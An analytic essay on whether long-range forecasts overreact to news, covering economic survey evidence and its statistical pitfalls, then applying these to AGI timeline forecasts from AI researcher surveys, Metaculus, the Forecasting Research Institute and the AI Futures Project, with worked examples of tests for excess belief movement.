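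Someone who never changes her forecast makes no revisions, so a fixed outlook doesn't by itself produce a negative slope. But it can distort the consensus when people join or leave the panel. Suppose nine forecasters expect long-run growth of 2% and a tenth expects 3.5%, so the average is 2.15%. If the tenth doesn't answer the next survey, the average falls to 2%, a revision of −0.15 points without any news. This works like random noise and matters most at long horizons, where people otherwise revise little.

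### Too few independent outcomes

A survey can contain thousands of long-range forecasts but very few separate outcomes. Halperin and Mazlish's longest series begin in 1989, and forecasts made that year for six to ten years ahead cover 1995 to 1999. Since they exclude outcomes from 2020 on, each country has at most five non-overlapping five-year periods. Two forecasts made six months apart usually cover the same five years, so a single unexpected recession makes both wrong.

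Treating overlapping forecasts as independent makes results look far too precise. Halperin and Mazlish use Driscoll–Kraay standard errors, which allow errors to be correlated across countries and between nearby dates but work best with many dates. At six to ten years, they report a standard error of 0.04 for the slope of −0.44 on the earlier forecast. If all variables are measured in standard deviations, about 600 independent forecasts would give a standard error of that size. But only the G7 countries have records long enough for five non-overlapping periods, which gives at most 140 outcomes across the four variables, and each of the other countries provides fewer. Even these outcomes are not independent, because consumption is correlated with GDP and recessions in France are correlated with recessions in Germany. The true standard error is probably larger, although the slope would still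 be clearly negative if the standard error were three times as large. The slope on revisions is less affected by this problem, because each revision contains mostly fresh news even when the outcomes overlap.

Short samples can also make rational forecasters look biased. Suppose researchers have only two surveys per country, and every country's first growth forecast is 2%. Growth then turns out one percentage point above or below the forecast, with equal probability. Half of any surprise lasts, so forecasters correctly raise or lower their second forecast by 0.5 percentage points. Growth in the second period is again one percentage point above or below the forecast, at random.

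The researchers now subtract each country's average forecast to allow for differences between countries. In countries where growth was surprisingly high, the average forecast is 2.25%, so the first forecast counts as low, and the error that followed it was positive. In countries where growth was surprisingly low, the first forecast counts as high, and the error that followed it was negative. High forecasts therefore appear to have been too high, and the slope of error on forecast is −2, even though nobody made a predictable mistake.

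The bias shrinks as the number of separate outcomes grows, so it is worst for long-range forecasts. One remedy is to leave out the country averages, and Halperin and Mazlish found broadly the same results when they did. They also measure how unusual a forecast is using only earlier forecasts, so later surprises can't affect the comparison. They drop any forecast with fewer than five earlier ones. Another remedy is simulation, which Bordalo and colleagues used for the whole stock market. Studies of individual companies have many more outcomes, but a single event, such as the internet bubble, can affect hundreds of them at once.

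In this table, "yes" means that the evidence survives the objection, "partly" that the objection could explain some of the result, and "no" that it could explain most of it:

| Evidence of overreaction | Noise | Learning | Few outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economic forecasts in many countries, 2–5 years ahead | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Economic forecasts in many countries, 6–10 years ahead | Partly | Partly | Partly |
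| Forecasts that were too high after high inflation, 18 countries | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Long-term growth forecasts for individual companies | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Switch from underreaction to overreaction in company earnings | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Long-term growth forecasts for the whole stock market | Partly | Partly | No |
| Expected stock returns in surveys | No | Partly | Partly |

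## Whether the finding applies to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

Some people who read that long-range forecasts overreact will want to apply this to AI, since the long-range forecasts they hear about most now often concern it. An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution for when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Most people quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached that level.

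The case for discounting changes in these forecasts goes like this:

1. Long-range forecasts overreact to news on average.
2. A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive is a long-range forecast of the same kind.
3. The news that changes it is about as weak as the news that changes long-range economic forecasts.
4. So when the forecast moves, a reader should assume that it has moved too far.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. The closest is a February 2026 update to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It suggests that the swing from urgency in early 2025 to calm that October "probably overshot", and that the swing back to urgency was probably overshooting too. It therefore treats disappointing and exciting news alike, as a theory of overreaction should. In July 2026, Rob Wiblin, the organisation's podcast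 host, added in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that moods about AI had moved "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". His evidence mostly concerns the industry's mood, which can swing further than the dates people forecast. He brought his own forecast forward by only about a year.

Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the study of economic forecasts in 89 countries, has also discussed what can be learned about AI timelines from financial markets, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines*. One question was whether interest rates would rise if investors expected AI to transform the economy.

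Other writers argue that people react too little to news about AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed in 2023 that many people become much more worried about AI each time a better model comes out, even though they could have predicted better models.

### An event that happens at most once

The survey evidence concerns quantities such as growth and inflation, which have a new value every year. An economist who predicts unusually fast growth can compare her forecast with decades of past growth, and she soon finds out how accurate her earlier forecasts were. People who forecast the arrival of AGI have no past cases to compare with, and they will learn the right answer at most once.

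The explanation that best fits the long-range evidence is that news distorts people's idea of what is normal. That explanation can't apply directly to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, because an arrival date has no normal value to which it returns.

The usual test for overreaction, a regression of forecast errors on forecast revisions, also fails here because everyone is forecasting the same event. Suppose 200 people give a date for AGI this year and another next year, and AGI arrives in 2040. Each person's error is 2040 minus their latest date. If AGI arrived in 2060 instead, every error would be 20 years larger, which would raise the regression's intercept by 20 and leave its slope unchanged. The slope depends only on the forecasts, so it can't show whether people overreacted, even after AGI has arrived.

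Halperin and Mazlish found that overreaction kept growing up to the surveys' longest horizon, six to ten years, but their data can't show whether it would be stronger still in forecasts 30 years ahead.

### Lasting and temporary changes in pace

Laboratory participants overreacted least when forecasting series in which changes last. AI ability looks like such a series, since researchers don't forget how to build a model once they have built it. If people handle lasting changes well, their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive would need little correction for overreaction.

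However, a date depends on the pace of progress as well as the level reached, and a faster pace may not last. If a forecaster thinks AGI is T years away at the current pace, and the pace rises by a fraction g for good, the new waiting time is:

new waiting time = T / (1 + g)

If progress becomes 20% faster, a 30-year wait shrinks to 25 years and a 3-year wait to 2.5 years. The forecaster who expected the longer wait moves her date by five years and the other moves hers by six months, but both have responded to the news in the same way and neither is biased. Large changes in distant dates therefore don't prove overreaction by themselves. Larger changes after news of slower progress don't prove it either, because a 20% slower pace turns 30 years into 37.5, a change of 7.5 years instead of 5.

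The same forecasters should respond very differently to news that doesn't last:

| News | 30-year wait becomes | 3-year wait becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Pace 20% faster for good | 25 | 2.5 |
| Pace 20% faster for two years, then back to normal | 29.6 | 2.6 |
| A single jump worth six months of progress | 29.5 | 2.5 |

In the middle row, researchers do 2.4 years' worth of work in two years and so save 0.4 years, however far away AGI is. Someone who mistakes this burst for a lasting change moves a 30-year forecast by 5 years, more than twelve times as far as she should, and a 3-year forecast by 0.5 years, 1.25 times as far as she should. Mistaking temporary changes in pace for lasting ones would therefore produce overreaction that grows with the horizon, even if there is no normal level to return to. This seems to me the best argument for applying the finding to AI.

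Whether people make this mistake depends on how long changes in pace last, and so far there has been only about one change to learn from. Wiblin cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests of AI models. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast from September 2024. It was still rising at the faster rate in mid-2026, nearly two years later, so anyone who had dismissed the acceleration as a short burst would have been wrong.

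But there are specific reasons to doubt that the faster pace can last for decades. 80,000 Hours points out that AI companies have grown by taking chips, electricity and engineers from the rest of the economy, and that by about 2032 there may be little left to take. If progress is 20% faster for six years and then returns to normal, a forecast of AGI in 30 years moves forward by only 1.2 years. A forecast of AGI in three years moves forward by six months, as it would if the faster pace were permanent, because AGI would arrive before the slowdown. Forecasters with distant dates should therefore give recent progress much less weight, but they need to estimate when growth will slow, and a general rule for discounting doesn't provide that estimate.

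### Near dates and mixed evidence

Many median forecasts for advanced AI are no longer distant. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the economic surveys, average forecasts clearly move too little only for the current year, so a date four years away would, if anything, call for a small discount.

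A median also doesn't fully describe how far ahead a forecaster is looking. Kokotajlo's distribution has a long tail, with a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. News about next year's models and news about 2050 both affect the forecast, and the evidence on horizons doesn't show how to combine them.

Some of the news is strong and some is weak. Ajeya Cotra (2026) described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* how quickly events overtook a forecast she made on 14 January. The forecast concerned time horizon, a measure used by METR, the AI-testing organisation where she works. An AI's time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the AI completes about half the time. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and she expected 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

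By early March, METR had put a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Cotra now guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the human times for the rest. Still, the model solved 14 of those 19 tasks at least once, so the direction of the news was clear.

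Her January forecast looked less than a year ahead, and it changed too little in response to recent progress, which is what the economic surveys would lead one to expect at that horizon. She had been using a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, based on the trend since 2019, although progress had recently been faster. Her example also shows how much depends on the period that a forecaster takes as typical:

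| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Time horizon at the end of 2026 | Years from 5 hours to a 2,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019–2025 | 16 hours | 5.0 |
| 118 days | From 2024 | 43 hours | 2.8 |
| 3.5 months | 2025 only | 54 hours | 2.5 |

Cotra calculated the third column. The last column applies the same doubling times to a task that would take a person about a working year, which needs 8.6 doublings. A forecaster can halve the predicted wait by choosing a different starting year for the trend, without any new information.

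Progress on software tasks is weaker evidence about AGI than about coding. Wiblin argues that AI companies have put more effort into coding than any other skill, and that computers can check code automatically, so models can learn from a huge number of attempts. He contrasts this with a café in Stockholm managed by an AI. The AI hired baristas and found an electricity supplier, but in two months the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Nobody has a measure that would show whether AI is improving faster at messy work like running a café or at well-defined tasks. So a new coding result can justify a large change to a coding forecast and a much smaller change to an AGI forecast.

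Cotra's own forecasts illustrate the difference. Her expected time horizon for the end of the year more than quadrupled, but her probability that AI would fully automate AI research by then was 10% in January, and in March 10% still seemed about right to her. (Other forecasters had told her in between that it looked a bit high.)

### Repeated surprises in one direction

If AI keeps beating expectations, perhaps forecasters should move their dates by more than each surprise seems to warrant. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, so if she is sure she will think AGI is near once she sees next year's models, she should believe it already. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore looks like underreaction, and making each revision smaller would worsen it.

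Lewis (2023) explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably* why such a run doesn't have to be a mistake. The rule concerns the average of all possible later beliefs, so a small chance of a big change can balance a large chance of a small one in the opposite direction. Suppose that each year, if AGI hasn't already arrived, there is a 10% chance that it will. The probability that it arrives within the next five years is 41%. If it hasn't arrived after one year, the probability for the same deadline falls to 34%, and with each further year without AGI it falls to 27%, 19% and then 10%. These revisions all go the same way, but the forecaster is right to make them, because each year there was also a 10% chance that the probability would jump to 100%.

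Her median date is also always about 6.6 years away, so it moves a year later with each year that AGI doesn't arrive. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a sceptical post, predicts that in 2028 people will find timelines a little longer than they thought and still say that AGI is "just around the corner". An unbiased forecaster could say the same thing, so it wouldn't necessarily be a sign of muddled thinking.

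The passage of time can explain why forecast dates get later, but not why they get earlier. For an unbiased forecaster's date to keep getting earlier, the unlikely big change has to be bad news for progress. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that research stalls, which would make her expected date 18 years later. To be unbiased, she must make the date 2 years earlier in each year without a stall, since 0.9 × 2 = 0.1 × 18. There is a 59% chance of no stall in five years, in which case she will have revised her date in the same direction every year, by ten years in total. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* makes the same argument about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

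A reply to that post suggests that people may instead be counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose a forecaster hears several colleagues say, one after another, that AGI is close. If they all read the same report, she should count it once, but she may move her date a little each time. Her forecasts would then show a steady trend because she had overreacted, and she should undo some of the movement rather than extrapolate it.

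A run of revisions in one direction is therefore consistent with underreaction, overreaction and no bias at all. Reversals are more informative, but only if there are many of them. When a forecaster gives a probability p that AGI will arrive by a certain date, her later changes should, on average, satisfy:

sum of squared changes until the answer is known = p · (1 − p)

This holds because changes in an unbiased forecast can't predict one another, so their variances add up to the variance of the final answer. From a starting probability of 50%, the squared changes should total 0.25 on average, which equals 25 changes of ten percentage points. A forecaster who drops from 50% to 30% and returns to 50% every year adds 0.08 a year, so after about three years she has moved more than an unbiased forecaster would on average. From 10%, the expected total is 0.09, which equals 900 changes of one point,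 or about 17 years of weekly changes. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that such frequent small changes are consistent with rational behaviour, and this calculation supports that claim.

### What to pull a forecast towards

Anyone who discounts a change in a forecast also has to decide what to move the forecast back towards. The survey evidence suggests that forecasters who revise too much should move back towards their previous forecast, and those whose views are too extreme should move towards their usual forecast. Many people would instead choose a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened in the past.

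Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster moves her median for AGI from 2032 to 2036 after some disappointing results. Her forecasts over the previous ten years averaged 2048. For a base rate, she uses Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. If researchers have tried for n years without success, the rule gives an even chance of success within the next n + 1 years. Counting from 1956, when AI research began as a field, that is 71 years from now, or 2097. This is what happens if she moves a quarter of the way towards each:

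| Moved towards | Year | Discounted median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 2036 |
| Previous forecast | 2032 | 2035 |
| Average of her past forecasts | 2048 | 2039 |
| Base rate | 2097 | 2051 |

So a reader who thinks she overreacted to the latest news should expect AGI sooner than she does now, while one who thinks her forecast is extreme should expect it later. The advice to "discount the change" is incomplete without a target to move the forecast toward.

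For a forecaster correcting for overreaction, moving back towards her previous forecast is the easiest choice to defend, because it directly follows the claim that people react too much to news. But her previous forecast may itself have been an overreaction to exciting news a year earlier, and moving back towards it would then restore that mistake. Moving towards the average of her past forecasts makes sense for growth, which tends to return to its average, but her past AGI forecasts mainly reflect what she believed before she had seen today's models.

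The base rate doesn't depend on her earlier opinions, but it leaves out almost everything anyone has learned about AI. It also depends on whether she counts calendar years or years of researchers' work. Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so counting researchers' work would give a much earlier date.

Combining the probabilities in two forecasts is also better than averaging their years. She could give her own distribution a weight of three-quarters and the base rate a weight of one-quarter. Suppose her chance of AGI within m years is m/(m + 10) and the base rate's is m/(m + 71), so their medians are 10 and 71 years. The median of the combination is about 2041, whereas averaging the medians gives 2051. The combination still gives the base rate's remote dates a share of the probability, but they delay its median less than they delay the average.

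The size of the discount, a quarter, is also a guess. The slopes from the economic surveys can't replace it, because they are measured in standard deviations and don't translate into a share of an AI forecaster's revision.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Someone who can't tell how far to discount a forecast could rely less on any single year. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), Toby Ord argues that people should have broad timelines, which spread their probability over a wide range of years, rather than short or long ones.

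Ord's main reason is that experts still disagree after seeing much the same evidence. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, while Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts is 2030. A narrow forecast implies that one of them has almost no chance of being right, and few people know enough to judge that. Ord also notes that the experts' own distributions are wide. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely single year, but he gives only a 27% chance that expert-level AI will exist by then, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050.

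Ord's median date for the arrival of AI that could transform the world is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He suggests that a mixture of Kokotajlo's, Erdil's and Ajeya Cotra's distributions would be a reasonable forecast.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since AI could replace remote workers in one year and match top experts in another. The experts also read each other, so their agreement that the range is wide is less independent than it looks. A distribution can also be too wide. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the American government, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. Wiblin, who quotes him, agrees, but still thinks a slower path into the mid-2030s is quite possible.

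Breadth does not make a forecaster less responsive to news. In fact, someone who is very uncertain should usually move further. In the simplest statistical model, the share of a surprise that she should accept is:

share = her variance / (her variance + variance of the noise in the news)

If a piece of evidence points to a date with a typical error of 5 years, a forecaster whose own uncertainty is 3 years should move 26% of the way towards that date, and one whose uncertainty is 15 years should move 90% of the way. Large revisions are therefore easier to justify for people who are more uncertain about the date, which is another reason not to treat the size of a revision as evidence of overreaction.

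Revising the median matters less for decisions when the forecast is broad. Suppose two forecasters both expect AGI in 12 years, one with an 80% interval of 8 to 18 years and the other with one of 3 to 48. Both learn that progress has permanently sped up by 20%, so both medians fall to 10 years. If their distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the chance of arrival within ten years rises from 28% to 50% for the narrow forecaster, and from 43% to 50% for the broad one. If the news turns out to be wrong, the narrow forecaster has made a much larger mistake about the chance that a ten-year project will finish before AGI arrives.

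Ord applies a similar lesson to his own work. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at about one in five. He used to think it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. If exciting news raised the chance to one in four, the case for writing the book would be only slightly weaker.

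## How AI timeline forecasts have moved since 2016

Nobody can yet check forecasts of when AGI will arrive against the outcome, but it is possible to study how the forecasts have changed. Forecasters who react too little to news should keep moving their dates in the same direction as they catch up, while those who react too much should later reverse some of their changes. An unbiased forecaster can also show either pattern over a few revisions. Published dates also change for reasons unrelated to news, because researchers reword a question, ask different people or report a different statistic.

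### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers from its four rounds were 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in a round that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

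The forecast date moved earlier by 2 years, then 12, then 5, and the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. Three moves in the same direction are weak evidence of underreaction, because that would happen a quarter of the time even if each move were equally likely to go either way.

The 12-year move also coincides with a change in who answered. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew on authors from NeurIPS and ICML, as the 2016 survey had. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 round, drew on authors from six conferences and journals, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. OpenAI also released ChatGPT between the two rounds, and the averages can't show how much of the move came from that news and how much from the change in respondents.

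The move from 2047 to 2042 is easier to interpret, because AI Impacts drew its 2024 sample from the same six conferences and journals. It emailed 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. The researchers said people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. If those people expect advanced AI sooner than academics do, and fewer of them answer each survey, the surveys understate how far opinion has moved.

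The wording of the question matters even more. AI Impacts asks some respondents when every occupation will become fully automatable. These are the 50% years, with the number of years away in brackets:

| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Every occupation is automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 (37) | 2164 (142) |
| 2023 | 2047 (24) | 2116 (93) |
| 2024 | 2042 (18) | 2098 (74) |

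In 2024, the dates in the two columns were 56 years apart, about three times as far as the first date had moved in eight years. They should be close, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. The researchers aren't sure why the gap is so large.

Between 2022 and 2023 the occupations date moved 48 years earlier and the tasks date 12 years earlier, but the expected wait fell by about 35% in both cases. In the next round the waits fell by 20% and 25%. The 35% fall is roughly what would result if both groups had decided that progress was about one and a half times as fast as they used to think. A permanent change of pace should move a distant date by more years than a near one, so the larger move in the occupations date need not mean stronger overreaction at a longer horizon.

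Surveys that define AGI differently can appear to show a revision in forecasts where there is none. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five. The median answer is therefore about 2030, twelve years earlier than in the latest AI Impacts survey. But Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower bar than the AI Impacts definition, which requires AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

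### Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can answer a question and change the answer later. It has two long-running questions about general AI, one about a "weakly general" system and one about a more capable system. For the harder question, a single system must pass a Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out, have general robotic abilities, and do well on a set of knowledge tests. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed a median forecast of August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

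*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compares the harder question's median 15 days before and 15 days after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The median moved earlier around 17 of the dates and later around 13. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven more than half the time, so the count shows no sign that forecasters repeatedly had to catch up with the news. However, it ignores the size of the moves, and many of the periods overlap.

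A release that pushed the median later could still be good news about AI in general. Andrews and Farboodi looked at other Metaculus questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040. On those, forecasters on average seemed to treat even the 13 releases that pushed the median later as good news about progress, though less good than the other 17. Some apparent reversals in one series may therefore come from details of its definition, such as the requirement for robotic abilities.

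The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions the same experts repeatedly, so changes between rounds come mostly from people changing their minds, which may not be true of the AI Impacts surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

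The institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, put the median year for AGI at 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel thought about 80% likely, so the typical expert gave only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The report also defines AGI strictly, as an AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

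### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts every few months, so reversals should be easier to spot there. But it also changes which milestone it emphasises. These are Daniel Kokotajlo's dates:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Around New Year 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
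| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

The AI 2027 team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his automated-coder date earlier by more than a year, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. A commenter on the LessWrong copy pointed out that their dates now lay between their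 original ones and those from the end of 2025. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the same year as in the original scenario.

Overreaction would produce this pattern, but some of the apparent movement came from comparing two different statistics. When the dates got later, the Guardian and other newspapers reported a delay. The team replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the journalists had compared its old most likely year with a new median. AI forecasts have a long tail of late dates, so the median usually falls after the most likely year. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts has been 2028 while his median was 2030, so switching from one to the other adds two years even if his forecast hasn't changed.

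The team's assumptions also changed. One reason for the April move was a different threshold for the automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, the three forecasters decided that all their forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had already been assuming this, although the team's published notes implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Their dates moved slightly earlier in August, possibly in part because of this change.

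In Kokotajlo's simplest method, changing one uncertain input can move the forecast date by a year. The method is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. He estimated in August that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of about 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, it arrives in November 2027. If today's uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a study of programmers, it arrives in May 2029, though METR thought its study understated the speed-up.

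The November revision had a clearer cause. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In August, Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher an even chance by the end of 2028, about 26 months after the METR report. A permanent doubling of the pace would cut 26 months to 13, moving the date to December 2027. A pace of 1.3 times would move it to July 2028, and 3 times to August 2027. The size of the revision is therefore about right if the acceleration lasts and the earlier forecast included none of it. Kokotajlo had already expected some acceleration by then, so halving the remaining time is slightly too much, although the team says it had expected far less than this.

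People disagreed about how much of this was news. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he made only minor changes to his forecast because he had already made the major ones. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He thinks anyone who made a big revision had been wrong beforehand, which amounts to saying they had underreacted. He also says the acceleration is clear only when the data include models the companies haven't released, so most outside forecasters could not have seen it.

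Ramez Naam takes the opposite view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses OpenAI's data on real work inside the company to measure the length of task its AI completes 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark implied. If his measure is the better guide to AI research, forecasters will probably reverse some of the November revision.

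### Testing whether beliefs move too much

A forecaster who goes back and forth might be overreacting, or the news might really have been mixed. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to test this without knowing what the news was worth. It works on the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as AGI by the end of 2030. For each change in the probability from p to q, they define:

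movement = (q − p)²

uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)

The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is largest at 0.5 and zero when the forecaster is sure. Subtracting the second line from the first and simplifying gives the excess movement:

excess = (2p − 1)(p − q)

On average, a rational forecaster's next probability equals her current one, so p − q and the excess both average zero. A forecaster who changes her mind a lot should, on average, become correspondingly more certain.

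Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 0.30 to 0.50, then to 0.35 and then to 0.45:

| Change | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.0400 | −0.0400 | 0.0800 |
| 0.50 to 0.35 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.0100 | −0.0200 | 0.0300 |
| Total | 0.0725 | −0.0375 | 0.1100 |

She has moved by 0.0725 in total and is less certain than when she started, so her excess is 0.11. Overreaction would make this number positive on average.

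One path is weak evidence, though, because a rational forecaster could easily have followed it. Her probability at each step must equal the average of its possible next values, weighted by their chances. Suppose the first news will either raise her probability of AGI by 2030 from 0.30 to 0.50, which must then have a 60% chance, or rule it out. At 0.50, suppose that either AGI arrives or her probability falls to 0.35, which must have a 77% chance. At 0.35, suppose that it either rises to 0.45, with a 78% chance, or falls to zero. She then follows this exact path 36% of the time. Her excess is 0.11 on this path and averages about −0.06 over the others, so the average over all paths is zero.

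It takes a lot of movement on a single question to show that a forecaster moves too much. Starting from 0.30, a rational forecaster's total movement until the answer is known averages 0.21, so it exceeds 4.2 at most 5% of the time. The forecaster above would have to repeat her path about 58 times to reach 4.2. Augenblick and Rabin derive tighter limits, but also show that no single path of very small movements can prove that someone moves too little.

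Pooling many paths works better, and Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when the total movement is at least 3, or about 41 paths like this one. The paths need to be about different events, because 41 people who revise their AGI forecasts after the same METR report provide something closer to one observation than to 41. In data on nearly 300 geopolitical events, more than 3,000 forecasters moved about 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Those who moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, so excess movement seems to be a lasting trait. In prices from Betfair, a large betting market, Augenblick and Rabin found roughly the right amount of movement once they removed trading noise.

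The test can also mislead if someone stops it early. If a forecaster underreacts, her probability might creep up from 0.10 in steps of 0.05 until AGI arrives. Over the whole path, movement is 0.045 and uncertainty falls by 0.09, so the excess is −0.045, which correctly indicates underreaction. But if a researcher runs the test when her probability reaches 0.50, movement is 0.02 and uncertainty has risen by 0.16, so the excess is +0.18, which looks like overreaction. The same will happen with any group whose probabilities have been rising from a low level towards 50%, which probably describes many AGI forecasters.

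Nearly all the published series are median years, which the test can't use. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of best guesses about a quantity can move by any amount and still be rational, because nothing limits how large the news can be. Movement is limited only if the forecaster also states how uncertain she is. The expected squared movement of her mean date must then equal the expected fall in its variance. Discussing the team's model, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters said much the same, that uncertainty about the date should fall on average "or else we're messing something up". He added that it could easily rise if AI turned out to be further away, since the probability would then spread over more years.

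Careless answers also count as movement. In the comments on the April update, one forecaster described his position relative to Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected himself after looking more closely at his own numbers, though no news had arrived in between. He remarked that his views weren't very stable on reflection. Small errors like this hardly affect the test, but large ones add to the excess movement, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest treating those as a fault in the forecaster.

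### Short-range forecasts with known answers

Forecasts of AI progress over a year or so can be checked against outcomes, and some have been too high and others too low. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark scores suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR later estimated a factor of about 2. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon also proved too low within two months.

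*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in August 2025 experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. METR's estimate is of a different measure and falls short of a tripling, so it doesn't settle whether the forecast event will happen, but that event now looks much closer.

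Other forecasts were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters overestimated benchmark scores for that year. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores, so they were probably among those who overestimated most. The author doesn't think forecasters as a whole should change their views much as a result. Lower-than-expected scores support the views of people who expect human-level AI to take longer because they expect slow progress on benchmarks. Other people expect it to take longer because they don't think benchmarks measure progress towards it, and the scores don't support their view.

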